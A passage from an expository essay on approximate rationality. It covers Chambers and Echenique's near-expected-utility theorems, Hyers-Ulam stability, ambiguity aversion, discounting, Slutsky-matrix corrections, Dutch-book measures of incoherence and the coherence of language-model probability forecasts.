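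Tracking utility instead of probabilities gives a much better bound. Take a lottery with a middle prize that has probability a, and let r be the lottery over the remaining prizes. By ε-independence, we can replace the middle prize with its equivalent chance of the best prize if we also change the probability of this part of the lottery from a to some a′ less than ε away. The new lottery is exactly as good as the old one, but its expected utility ℓ differs by |a − a′| times the difference in utility between the middle prize and r, and so by less than ε. Once we do this for all n − 2 middle prizes, only the best and worst prizes remain, and u and ℓ are equal for lotteries over those two. So δ is below (n − 2)ε. With ten prizes and ε = 0.02, that is 0.16, which is still a useful guarantee.

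This argument assumes, as Theorem 1 does, that the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes and that the agent prefers higher chances of the best. Theorem 2 also needs these conditions, though it doesn't list them.

Chambers and Echenique leave open whether the converse of Theorem 2 holds, that is, whether an agent whose utility function is close to an expected utility function must nearly satisfy independence. A simple example shows that the converse is false. Suppose someone finds a hat, a scarf and a pair of gloves equally good, and none of the three is the best or worst prize. She maximises expected utility, except that she gets 0.01 of extra utility from a coin flip between the hat and the gloves. (To keep her preferences continuous, we can let the bonus fade out gradually for similar lotteries.) Her utility function is within 0.01 of an expected utility function. But every mixture of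 the scarf and the gloves is only as good as the gloves, so none is as good as the coin flip between the hat and the gloves, and she violates ε-independence however large ε is.

A large correction to the shares in a mixture can reflect a very small difference in utility when the lotteries in the mixture are nearly equally good, because changing their shares then barely changes the mixture's value. Equivalent chances avoid this problem because the mixture is always between the best prize and the worst.

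### What the 0.02 measures

The 0.02 in the Allais example is not the ε in either theorem. We can check this by computing the prospect theory agent's equivalent chances, with 4,000 as the best prize and 0 as the worst.

| Lottery | Prospect theory value | Equivalent chance (u) | Expected utility (ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B: 3,000 for certain | 0.856 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
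| C: 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.251 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| D: 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.249 | 0.198 | 0.234 |
| 27% chance of 3,000 | 0.262 | 0.214 | 0.253 |
| 70% chance of 3,000 | 0.527 | 0.582 | 0.656 |

The sure 3,000 has an equivalent chance of 0.937, so reduction requires D to have a quarter of that, or 0.234. The agent gives D only 0.198, a violation of more than 0.036. With a 70% chance of 3,000, the violation is about 0.074. The agent therefore satisfies ε-reduction only if ε is above 0.074, nearly four times the 0.02 that seemed to repair its choices.

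The repair looked small because the agent strongly prefers B to A. Independence requires only that the agent prefer D to C, and because the gap between B and A is large, the agent can undervalue D considerably before that preference reverses. In the original problem the preference has only just reversed, so a slightly higher chance of winning restores it. The ε in the theorems, by contrast, measures the full amount by which the agent undervalues a lottery.

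By ℓ, the agent loses 0.234 − 0.200 = 0.034 by choosing C over D, a moderate loss equivalent to a 3.4 percentage point drop in the chance of winning 4,000. But ℓ is only one possible expected utility function, chosen to match the agent's values for sure prizes. An expected utility maximiser who values 3,000 at exactly 0.8 is indifferent in both problems, so she loses nothing by choosing B and C. We therefore can't tell from the two choices alone how far the agent is from maximising expected utility. We also need to know how strongly it prefers B to A, which the equivalent chances measure.

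ℓ is also not the closest expected utility function. The prospect theory agent gives extra weight to certainty, and ℓ includes this extra weight in the value of 3,000, so it overestimates how much the agent values every uncertain chance of 3,000. Lowering the value of 3,000 from 0.937 to 0.89 reduces the largest gap among lotteries between 3,000 and nothing from about 0.074 to about 0.047.

Chambers and Echenique also plot a gap of about 0.1 between prospect theory and expected utility, but on a different scale from the theorem's. For example, prospect theory values A at 0.700, which is 0.1 below its 80% chance of the best prize. On the theorem's scale, A is worth exactly 0.8 because its equivalent chance is 80% by definition. The plotted gap therefore doesn't estimate δ, and we can't compare it with the theorem's bound.

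### Which agents the theorem covers

Theorem 1 applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. An agent whose preferences run in a circle has no utility function u for ℓ to be close to, even if each preference in the circle is very slight. Most people in the budget experiments violated GARP, so they had no such utility function, at least if they always preferred more and their tastes didn't change. When Dembo and colleagues told participants all the probabilities, inconsistent rankings and dominated choices accounted for most of their shortfall from expected utility, and the theorem addresses only the remainder.

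An agent can rank all lotteries consistently and still sometimes prefer a dominated one. If it satisfies the axioms, the theorem still applies and limits the loss from such a choice to 2δ.

Random choice doesn't fit either, since an agent that prefers A on one occasion and B on the next has no fixed ranking. An experimenter could average the agent's switching points over many trials and treat the averages as equivalent chances. But if the switching points vary by 0.05 from trial to trial, she would need many repetitions to establish that ε is below 0.02.

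The condition that the best lottery is a sure prize excludes some sensible preferences. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer to toss a coin rather than give the treat outright to either child. If she likes no sure prize as much as that coin toss, her best lottery is a mixture. One remedy is to describe the prizes more fully, so that getting the treat after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from simply being given it.

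Even for an agent that meets all these conditions, no finite experiment can establish ε, because the axiom covers every possible mixture. Each measured violation only sets a lower bound on ε. In the table, D alone would have given a bound of about 0.037, half of what the 70% chance of 3,000 requires. The index of mistaken beliefs from Echenique and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs only a finite set of choices, but it describes only those choices. The theorem's guarantee extends to unobserved choices, but only if the axiom holds for them too. The same is true of the analogous results that Chambers and Echenique prove for uncertainty and time.

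## Why does the same result hold for uncertainty, time and demand, and where does it fail?

Chambers and Echenique's results for uncertainty and time go back to a question in pure mathematics. In the autumn of 1940, Stanislaw Ulam gave a talk on unsolved problems at the University of Wisconsin and asked whether a function that almost satisfies an equation must lie near one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers, who taught there, heard the talk and published a partial answer in 1941, according to his grandson's account (Singleton, 2006, *The Life and Work of D.H. Hyers, 1913-1997*).

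*On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation* (Jung, 2013) states the question in general form, for functions h where h(xy) is always close to h(x)h(y). Each product can be any group operation, such as adding or multiplying numbers.

### Hyers's proof

Hyers studied the equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Functions that satisfy it are called additive, and for ordinary functions of one number they are simply the straight lines f(x) = cx. Suppose that f only almost satisfies the equation, with

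|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε for all x and y.

Hyers proved that some additive function a lies within ε of f everywhere, and that a(x) is the limit of f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ as n grows.

Setting y = x gives |f(2x) − 2f(x)| ≤ ε, so f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Replacing x with 2x and dividing the inequality by 4 shows that f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2. Each further doubling halves the possible change, so the sequence f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converges, and its limit is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + ... = ε of f(x). The limit is additive because applying the original inequality to 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy and dividing by 2ⁿ leaves an error of at most ε/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

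For example, suppose a shop rounds every bill down to a whole dollar, and let f(x) be what a customer pays for goods worth x dollars. Two items at $2.60 cost her $2 each if she pays for them separately, but $5 together. This $1 difference is the largest possible for any two purchases. For 32 such items she pays $83, or about $2.594 each. As the order grows, the price per item approaches the true price of $2.60, and her bill is always within $1 of what the goods are worth.

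The proof works because the error stays the same size while we divide by larger and larger numbers. It still works if the error grows slowly enough. *On the stability of the linear mapping in Banach spaces* (Rassias, 1978) allows errors of up to ε(|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ) with p below 1. Doubling x then multiplies the permitted error by 2ᵖ, which is less than the 2 that we divide by. The distance between f and the additive function can now grow with |x|, but it is at most a fixed multiple of ε|x|ᵖ (about 3.4 when p = 1/2).

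As Singleton reports, other mathematicians extended this to every p except 1. The function f(x) = εx log₂ x, for positive x, shows why it fails at p = 1. Here f(x + y) exceeds f(x) + f(y) by at most ε(x + y), a small fraction of the quantities involved. But f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ equals f(x) + nεx, which grows without limit as n increases, so no straight line stays near f, even if we allow a gap proportional to x.

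So a uniform bound on the violations guarantees that there is an ideal function nearby. Violations that grow more slowly than the quantities themselves allow a weaker guarantee, and violations that grow in proportion to the quantities may allow no guarantee.

### Anderson's principle

Hyers's method needs an equation of the right form and a way to keep doubling, but in 1986 Robert Anderson described a much more general phenomenon, which he called "almost implies near". Aguiar and Serrano (2014), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality*, use a version that requires the measure of violation to be continuous and the set of objects under study to be compact. Compact means that any infinite sequence of objects in the set has a subsequence that converges to an object in the set. Under these conditions, for every distance δ > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that any object with a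 violation below ε lies within δ of an object with no violation.

The proof is by contradiction. If the claim were false, there would be a sequence of objects whose violations shrink to zero although each is at least δ away from every ideal object. By compactness, a subsequence would converge to a limit. By continuity, that limit would have no violation, so it would be ideal. The subsequence would then come arbitrarily close to an ideal object, which contradicts the assumption that every object in it is at least δ away.

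Compactness matters because without it, violations can shrink towards zero even as points move farther and farther from any point with no violation. For example, if each number x ≥ 0 has violation x/(1 + x²), only 0 has no violation, but 1,000 has a violation of about 0.001 despite being far from 0.

The principle explains why results of this kind are so common, but it doesn't provide a formula for ε. It guarantees a nearby ideal when violations are small enough, but we can't use it to determine whether 0.02 is small enough. Hyers's theorem and the theorem for lotteries are more useful in practice because they give explicit bounds.

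### Bets with unknown probabilities

In Chambers and Echenique's model of uncertainty, a bet pays a sum of money in each of several states of the world, such as rain and dry weather. Nobody tells the agent how likely each state is. The agent is neutral towards risks with known probabilities. The utility u(x) of a bet x is the sure payment that the agent finds equally good, so ε and δ are amounts of money. An ideal agent assigns a probability pᵢ to each state i and values a bet at its expected payment, Σ pᵢxᵢ.

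If we average two bets, state by state, the ideal agent values the result at the average of their two values. The relaxed axiom allows an error of φ(x, y):

|u(½x + ½y) − ½u(x) − ½u(y)| ≤ φ(x, y).

If the error is never more than ε, some ideal agent's valuations are within 2ε of the actual agent's for every bet (Corollary 4). The error bound φ may also grow with the stakes. If the sum of φ(2ⁱx, 2ⁱy)/2ⁱ over all i stays below some number Θ for every pair of bets, the two agents' valuations differ by at most Θ (Theorem 3). The proof is essentially Hyers's. When the error is at most ε, averaging the bet 2x with a bet that pays nothing gives x, so u(2x)/2 is within ε of u(x). Further doublings add ε/2, ε/4 and so on, for a total of at most 2ε.

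Suppose an agent thinks that rain has a 40% chance but dislikes uncertainty. It values each bet at its expected payment minus 10 cents for every dollar of difference between the two possible payments, up to a maximum deduction of $2. It therefore values a $100 bet on rain at $38 and a $100 bet on dry weather at $58, which averages $48. But averaging the payments of the two bets gives a sure $50, which the agent values at $50, so the violation is $2. No violation can be larger, because the deduction is always between $0 and $2. Corollary 4 therefore guarantees an ideal agent within $4, though there is one within $2.

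We can recover this agent's beliefs from large bets. It values a $100 bet on rain at 38 cents per dollar staked and a $1,600 bet at nearly 39.9 cents. As the stake grows, the value per dollar approaches 40 cents, which matches the 40% probability the agent assigns to rain.

### Why ambiguity aversion can break the result

Without the $2 maximum, no ideal agent stays within a fixed distance of this one. The agent now values the $100 bet on rain at $30 and the $100 bet on dry weather at $50, a violation of $10. At stakes of $1 million, the violation is $100,000.

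This agent follows the maxmin expected utility model, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989. It considers a range of probabilities and values each bet using the one least favourable to that bet. Here the chance of rain ranges from 30% to 50%, so the agent uses a 30% chance of rain to value a bet on rain and a 50% chance to value a bet on dry weather. The formula that Dembo and colleagues fitted to people's choices under unknown probabilities takes this form when α = 1. Its violations grow in proportion to the stakes, measured in utility, whenever α differs from 1/2.

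No single probability can match the maxmin agent's values for both bets. If an ideal agent thinks rain has probability p, it values the $100 bets at 100p and 100(1 − p), which add up to $100. The maxmin agent's values add up to $80, so at least one of the ideal agent's values differs from the maxmin agent's by at least $10. The same reasoning applies at any stake, so at least one value always differs by at least 10% of the stake.

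Maxmin preferences are homothetic, which means that multiplying all payments by the same positive number never changes which bet the agent prefers. For such an agent, u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ is the same at every n, so Hyers's limit is u itself. If the limit is additive, so is u. A homothetic agent therefore either maximises expected utility exactly or has violations that grow too fast for Theorem 3 to apply.

This failure is less damaging if stakes are limited. If an ideal agent gives rain a 40% probability, its valuation of a bet differs from the maxmin agent's by 10% of the difference between the two payments. If no bet pays more than $100, the gap is never more than $10, which may be close enough for someone placing small bets.

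How close an agent comes to the ideal also depends on which ideal is used. Chambers and Echenique consider a weaker requirement, that if two bets are each at least as good as a sure sum c, so is any mixture of them. Maxmin agents satisfy it exactly. If an agent may value a mixture at up to ε less than c, the agent is within dε of a utility function that satisfies the requirement, where d is the number of states. This bound holds however large the stakes are, because the proof combines at most d bets instead of doubling indefinitely.

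Other models of ambiguity aversion do stay near expected utility. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), the agent gives each possible set of probabilities a weight. It computes the expected payment under each set, applies a function f to it, and takes the weighted average of the results. The agent maximises expected utility if f is a straight line and is averse to ambiguity if f curves downwards.

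One example is f(z) = z − e^(−z). For payments of zero or more, e^(−z) is never above 1, so f(z) is always within 1 of z. The agent's utility is therefore within 1 of the expected payment under its average probabilities, whatever the stakes (Corollary 7). Suppose the agent thinks that rain is either certain or impossible, with equal weight on each. A bet of $10 on rain is then as good as a sure $4.51, and a bet of $1,000 is as good as $499.50. The deduction for ambiguity approaches 50 cents and never exceeds it. (The size of the deduction depends on the unit of z. If f applied to thousands of dollars, the deduction would approach $500.)

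Chambers and Echenique argue that behaviour at high stakes determines whether an approximation exists. They do not claim that people stop caring about ambiguity when the stakes are high. The condition is hard to test because it depends on high stakes, and experiments rarely offer more than small sums. For example, the agent with the $2 maximum and the maxmin agent behave identically as long as the two payments differ by no more than $20.

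### Discounting

For choices over time, Chambers and Echenique assume that an agent values a reward X at date t at X·d(t), where d is its discount function and d(0) = 1. Stationarity, the axiom behind exponential discounting, requires that

d(s + t) = d(s)d(t).

This is an equation of Ulam's type, because d turns sums of delays into products of discount factors. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so log d satisfies Hyers's equation if and only if the agent is stationary. An error in log d corresponds to a percentage error in d.

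Suppose that d(s + t) is always within a factor of 1 + ε of d(s)d(t). By Hyers's theorem, some exponential γᵗ is within the same factor of d(t) at every date. Corollary 9 is nearly the same result, but it bounds the difference between the logarithms by ε. In Theorem 8, the size of the violations can vary. The distance between log d(t) and log γᵗ is then at most a weighted sum of the logarithms of the violations at dates t, 2t, 4t and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

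The first test case is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the agent multiplies the value of a reward t years away by βθᵗ but does not discount an immediate reward. With β = 0.7 and θ = 0.9, $120 in a year is worth 0.63 × $120 = $75.60 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. If we delay both rewards by ten years, the agent violates stationarity by switching to the $120. β now applies to both rewards, so only the extra year's factor of 0.9 matters, and 0.9 × $120 = $108 is more than $100.

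For any two delays of at least a year, d(s + t)/(d(s)d(t)) = βθ^(s+t)/(β²θ^(s+t)) = 1/β, or about 1.43. This violation is large but doesn't grow with the delays, so the theorem guarantees an exponential within a factor of 1.43 of d. Hyers's limit gives θᵗ as that exponential, and the bound is tight because d(t) is exactly 0.7 times θᵗ at every date after the present.

Multiplying an exponential by a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, so we can rescale 0.9ᵗ to bring it closer to d(t). Multiplying it by √0.7 puts it within a factor of about 1.20 of d(t) at every date, including the present. The agent therefore never passes up a reward that an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would value at more than about 1.43 times the one it takes, which is the square of that factor. For example, when the agent takes $100 now instead of $120 in a year, it gives up a reward that this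 discounter values at $108.

Hyperbolic discounting is different. The discount function is 1/(1 + kt), and

d(s + t)/(d(s)d(t)) = (1 + ks)(1 + kt)/(1 + k(s + t)).

For two equal delays t, this ratio is roughly kt/2 when t is large, so it has no upper limit. If k = 0.25 per year, a reward four years away is worth half as much as an immediate one, a reward 20 years away is worth 1/6 as much, and a reward 100 years away is worth 1/26. Exponential discounting that also halves the value in four years gives 1/32 at 20 years and about 1/33,500,000 at 100 years.

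No other exponential works either. If γ is below 1, γᵗ eventually becomes far smaller than 1/(1 + kt). If γ is 1 or more, γᵗ never falls, while 1/(1 + kt) approaches zero. Hyers's limit still exists, but it gives γ = 1, which means no discounting, because the limit depends only on distant dates and a hyperbolic discounter becomes ever more patient about those. The sum in Theorem 8 is exactly log(1 + kt) here, which is finite at each date but grows without bound over all dates. The theorem must therefore require a single bound that covers every date.

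The sum grows slowly, however, and an exponential can fit well over a limited period. With k = 0.25, the exponential 0.91 × 0.88ᵗ stays within about 10% of the hyperbolic function for the first ten years. Over 100 years, the best exponential is off by a factor of up to 1.8. The larger language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested made choices that looked more hyperbolic than exponential. For these models, the difference may be minor over the next few years, but it could be very large for choices between the present and the distant future, depending on which exponential is used for comparison.

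Chambers and Echenique also relax stationarity in a way that turns out not to relax it at all. Let F(t) = 1/d(t), the payment at date t that is worth $1 today, and suppose that F(t) grows without limit. If F(s + t) and F(s)F(t) never differ by more than some fixed amount, they are equal, and the agent discounts exponentially (Theorem 10). This follows from a 1979 result by Baker, Lawrence and Zorzitto, which we can derive from the identity

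F(r)[F(s + t) − F(s)F(t)] = [F(r)F(s + t) − F(r + s + t)] + [F(r + s + t) − F(r + s)F(t)] + F(t)[F(r + s) − F(r)F(s)].

With s and t fixed, each bracket on the right stays bounded as r grows, so the whole right-hand side is bounded too. F(r) on the left grows without bound, so the bracket it multiplies must be zero.

The allowed difference is fixed while F keeps growing, so the violation must shrink towards zero as a percentage. The quasi-hyperbolic agent fails this condition because its percentage violation is the same at every date after the present.

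### Consumer demand

A similar result holds for shoppers, if we know what a shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income instead of on just a few occasions. The Slutsky matrix describes how her purchases respond to prices. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which her purchases of good i change as the price of good j rises, if her income also rises just enough for her to afford her old basket. For an ideal shopper who spends her whole budget, the matrix has three properties:

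- It is symmetric. A rise in the price of pears affects her purchases of apples at the same rate as a rise in the price of apples affects her purchases of pears.
- Raising all prices by the same percentage, with compensation, changes nothing. A shopper who reacts to such a change suffers from money illusion.
- It is negative semidefinite. With compensation, she never buys more of a good because its price has risen, and the same holds for any combination of goods.

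Jerison and Jerison (1993), in *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand*, measured how far a shopper's demand violates symmetry and negative semidefiniteness. They used the size of each violation to bound the distance between the shopper's demand and a demand function that satisfies the violated property exactly.

They also explained what asymmetry means for behaviour. Suppose that prices and income change smoothly and end where they started. An ideal shopper can't become better off at every step, because she ends with the same options she began with. If a shopper's Slutsky matrix is asymmetric, her real income can appear to rise throughout, and the degree of asymmetry limits how fast. An earlier paper, *Approximately rational consumer demand and ville cycles*, relates the same measure to a shopper's distance from utility maximisation.

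Aguiar and Serrano treat all three properties together. They measure the size of the smallest correction that gives the matrix all three. To calculate this size, they square the correction's entries, add them up over a range of prices and incomes, and take the square root. They find the correction in three steps: they average the matrix with its mirror image to make it symmetric, make the smallest change that removes money illusion, and then remove any remaining tendency for demand to rise with price. The squared sizes of these three corrections add up to the squared size of the whole, so we can see how much each kind of departure contributes.

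One of their examples, from a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, is a shopper who ignores changes in the price of one good. Suppose that apples and pears both cost $1 a kilo and that she has $4. Ideally, she would spend half of it on each, whatever the prices. If she noticed changes in both prices, her Slutsky matrix would have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If she ignores changes in the price of pears, the second column becomes zero, so the rows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

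Averaging the matrix with its mirror image gives the rows (−1, ½) and (½, 0). Removing money illusion then gives (−½, ½) and (½, −½), which already satisfies the third condition. The total correction has size 1, and asymmetry and money illusion each account for half of its square.

The nearest ideal matrix belongs to a shopper who responds to both prices, but only half as strongly. The matrix our shopper would have if she paid attention is further away, at a distance of about 1.41. So even if the nearest ideal agent predicts her choices well, it may be a poor guide to what she wants.

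How close an agent seems to ideal also depends on which ideal we compare it with. Aguiar and Serrano apply their measure to a quasi-hyperbolic consumer who spreads her spending over three periods and keeps revising her plans. With β = 0.7, θ = 0.9 and one utility function, the measure is 0.074, all of it from asymmetry. With logarithmic utility, the measure is zero because she always spends about 46% of her money in the first period, 33% in the second and 21% in the third, whatever the prices. Spending in fixed shares maximises an ordinary utility function, so her purchases look perfectly rational even though she violates stationarity by a factor of 1.43.

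Aguiar and Serrano use Anderson's principle to infer from a small correction that there is a nearby demand function. They restrict prices and incomes to a bounded range and demand functions to a compact set, so violations cannot grow without limit. However, this approach gives no explicit formula linking the size of the correction to the distance to that function.

In practice, researchers observe only a few purchases. Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Classifying bounded rationality in limited data sets*, therefore look for the smooth demand function that fits those purchases and needs the smallest correction. They show that if two purchases contradict each other, as in the apples and pears example, every smooth demand function that fits the data violates negative semidefiniteness. If the data contain only longer cycles, with at least one strict comparison, every such function violates symmetry.

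Their simulations also show that a good CCEI does not guarantee a small correction. One simulated consumer had a CCEI of 0.965 but needed a correction of size 140, while another had a CCEI of 0.9999 and needed a correction of size 0.71. Prices typically varied by only about 5%, so no contradiction could cost much money, however strangely a consumer responded to price changes. The first consumer is unrealistic, though, because at equal prices her demand formula gives negative amounts of two of the three goods.

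## Does the same hold for degrees of belief?

An agent that isn't given probabilities has to use its own degrees of belief to maximise expected utility. An ideal agent's beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the probability axioms. No belief is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and if two events can't both happen, the belief that one of them will happen is the sum of the beliefs in each. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. "Almost implies near" also holds for beliefs, in a particularly simple form.

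### Dutch books

Suppose the forecaster considers a bet fair when its price matches her belief. She will then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the agent's own beliefs but the bets together guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing. Bruno de Finetti later proved that beliefs about a finite number of events allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them. We can therefore test beliefs for coherence without knowing what happened, much as Afriat's theorem lets us test purchases without knowing the shopper's utility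 function.

Doubling the bets doubles the loss, so a measure of incoherence has to divide the loss by the size of the bets. One measure of size is the stake, the $1 that each ticket pays if it wins. The forecaster loses 20 cents on a total stake of $2, or 10 cents per dollar. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) show in *Measures of incoherence* that no other combination of bets against these beliefs produces a larger loss per dollar staked.

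The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, if we measure distance by the largest change to any single belief. That distance is also 0.1. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that the guaranteed loss and the distance are always equal when the total stakes are capped at 1.

### Why the loss equals the distance

Let qᵢ be the agent's belief in event i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets from the agent and negative to sell them to her, with Σ|bᵢ| at most 1. The trader's profit is Σ bᵢ(tᵢ − qᵢ).

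The trader wants the largest profit that is safe in every possible outcome. We can treat this as a game against an opponent who picks the outcome after seeing the stakes. Letting the opponent pick by lottery changes nothing, because an average profit can't be lower than the lowest one. But a lottery over outcomes gives each event a probability pᵢ, and the sets of probabilities that arise this way are exactly the coherent beliefs. The guaranteed profit is therefore

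max over stakes b of (min over coherent p of Σ bᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)).

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't matter in a game of this kind, so we can let the opponent choose p first. The trader then does best by putting the whole stake on the event where pᵢ and qᵢ differ most, for a profit of max|pᵢ − qᵢ|. The opponent chooses the coherent p that makes this profit as small as possible, so it equals the distance from q to the nearest coherent beliefs.

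De Finetti's theorem follows, since the guaranteed profit is zero exactly when that distance is zero. The result is also stronger than the one for lotteries, where the bound on δ grew with the number of prizes. Here δ equals ε for any number of events, provided that ε is the guaranteed loss.

### Other limits on the bets

Schervish and colleagues consider six ways to limit the bets, and the choice of limit can reverse a comparison between two agents. The table compares the forecaster with a woman who knows that exactly one of 100 raffle tickets will win $1 but gives each ticket a 0.02 chance of winning, so she would pay $2 for the full set. It shows how much each agent is certain to lose under four of the limits.

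| Limit on the bets | Forecaster | Raffle player |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes add up to at most $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Each stake is at most $1 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| The agent's possible losses, added bet by bet, are at most $1 | $0.17 | $0.50 |
| The trader's possible losses, added bet by bet, are at most $1 | $0.25 | $0.01 |

The first limit makes the raffle player look nearly ideal, because none of her beliefs is off by more than 0.01. Under the second limit, the trader can bet the maximum on every event at once, so the guaranteed loss equals the sum of the changes needed rather than the largest one.

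As De Bona and Finger report, the philosopher Julia Staffel favours limiting the stake on each bet separately. She originally allowed only full stakes or none, but then some incoherent beliefs can't be exploited. Suppose someone gives probability 0.3 to rain on Saturday, 0.3 to rain on Sunday, 0.3 to rain on both days and 0.2 to rain on exactly one. The first two should add up to twice the third plus the fourth, but they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8. A trader can exploit this only by betting different amounts on different events, such as $1 on "both days" and 50 cents on each of the others. De Bona and Finger therefore allow any stake up to 1.

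The sum of the changes also limits how much incoherence can harm an agent's choices. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that the agent weights the utility of each possible state of the world by its belief in that state. It picks option x, while y is best by the nearest coherent beliefs p. By those beliefs, the loss is

Σ pᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) = Σ qᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the utilities in state i. The first sum on the right is at most 0, because the agent preferred x, and the second is at most Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. The agent is therefore an approximate maximiser of expected utility. But p may be far from the truth, and the guarantee covers only the loss as p measures it.

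Schervish and colleagues also apply their measures to the common habit of always testing at the 5% significance level, however noisy the measurement. In their example, a statistician tests whether a quantity is 0 or 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the 5% test is best for someone who gives 0 a prior probability of 0.76 when the measurement's standard deviation is 1, but 0.67 when it is 2. These priors conflict, because the noise in an instrument is no evidence about the quantity. By the third measure in the table, the statistician's guaranteed loss is up to about 8% of the amount at risk.

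### Why get closer to an ideal one can't reach?

No one with many beliefs can achieve full coherence. Thirty unrelated propositions can be true or false in over a billion combinations, and checking a set of beliefs for coherence is NP-hard, like computing Varian's index. Epistemologists such as Foley and Plantinga have therefore objected that appealing to ideal rationality makes the probability axioms an irrelevant or implausible standard for people. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality* (1996), Zynda replies that an unattainable ideal can still matter if we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it.

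In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) argues that becoming less incoherent can reduce guaranteed losses and improve accuracy at the same time, if it is done in the right way.

If an agent moves all its degrees of belief a tenth of the way in a straight line towards any coherent set, its distance from coherence falls by at least a tenth. Its guaranteed loss also falls by at least a tenth under either of the first two limits in the table.

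Becoming coherent protects the forecaster from exploitation, but it can make her beliefs less accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The forecaster's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she moves to 0.55 and 0.55, it falls to 0.505 either way, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.50. But she could also become coherent by keeping her belief in rain at 0.6 and lowering her belief in no rain to 0.4. No trader could then exploit her, but if it didn't rain, her score would rise to 0.72.

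The first route works because the Brier score is the squared distance between her beliefs and the truth. The coherent beliefs form a convex region that contains every possible truth. A straight step towards the nearest point in the region brings her closer to every point in it, including the truth. "Nearest" here means nearest in ordinary straight-line distance, because the distance measure must fit the measure of accuracy. Staffel shows that for any incoherent beliefs, some distance measure yields a path along which accuracy improves in every possible case and vulnerability to Dutch books falls.

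### When fixing one fault makes things worse

The theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, gives economists a general reason to distrust partial fixes. If an economy can't meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make it worse off.

Beliefs can behave the same way. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of four events: rain, no rain, rain with wind, and rain with thunder. She notices that the first two add up to 1.2 and lowers the probability of rain to 0.4. This removes that conflict, but she now considers rain with wind and rain with thunder each more likely than rain. If a trader can stake up to $1 on each belief, the forecaster's guaranteed loss has doubled from $0.20 to $0.40. She adjusted one belief to fit another and ignored the rest. If she had lowered the probability of no rain to 0.4 instead,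 all four beliefs would have been coherent.

A step in the recommended direction can also backfire if the agent has a second fault. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He gives 0.2 to heads, as he should, but also 0.2 to tails. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving there cuts his guaranteed loss from 0.3 per unit of stake to zero and improves his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, but his belief in heads no longer matches the chance he knows.

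Joshua can then choose between two options. F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while G loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the true chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. With his old beliefs, Joshua picks G if he relies on his belief in heads, and F if he relies on his belief in tails. With his new beliefs, he picks F either way, so he now always makes the worse choice even though his beliefs have become coherent and more accurate.

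Joshua should have moved towards 0.2 and 0.8. Going halfway, to 0.2 and 0.5, reduces his guaranteed loss exactly as much as going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, and gives a better expected Brier score (0.41 against 0.545). His score would get worse if the coin landed heads, but he knows that heads is unlikely. Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 improves his score however the coin lands, but that is attractive mainly to someone who has no evidence that heads is unlikely.

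I think this limits Staffel's answer but doesn't refute it. Konek acknowledges that Staffel offers a way to evaluate beliefs, not general advice on how to revise them. Another chapter of Staffel's book deals with agents who must satisfy several norms at once. Konek proposes replacing guaranteed losses with the average loss from acting on a belief across many possible decisions. He proves that, for beliefs about an event and its negation, if this measure and the accuracy measure are similar enough, some step towards coherence improves both, whether or not the event occurs.

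### Forecasts by language models

Language models will give a probability for almost anything, so researchers can test their coherence on a large scale. Andrews proposes penalising stated probabilities by the guaranteed loss on bets whose stakes add up to at most 1. This loss equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, so a penalty of 0.03 means the model's answers can be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.03.

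Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Paleka and co-authors asked models for logically related forecasts, such as the probabilities of an event and of its negation. They measured inconsistency by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts whatever the outcome. For the forecaster who gives an event and its negation 0.6 each, that improvement is 0.02 on the Brier score. Even models that used extended reasoning were substantially inconsistent, though stronger models have appeared since. More consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

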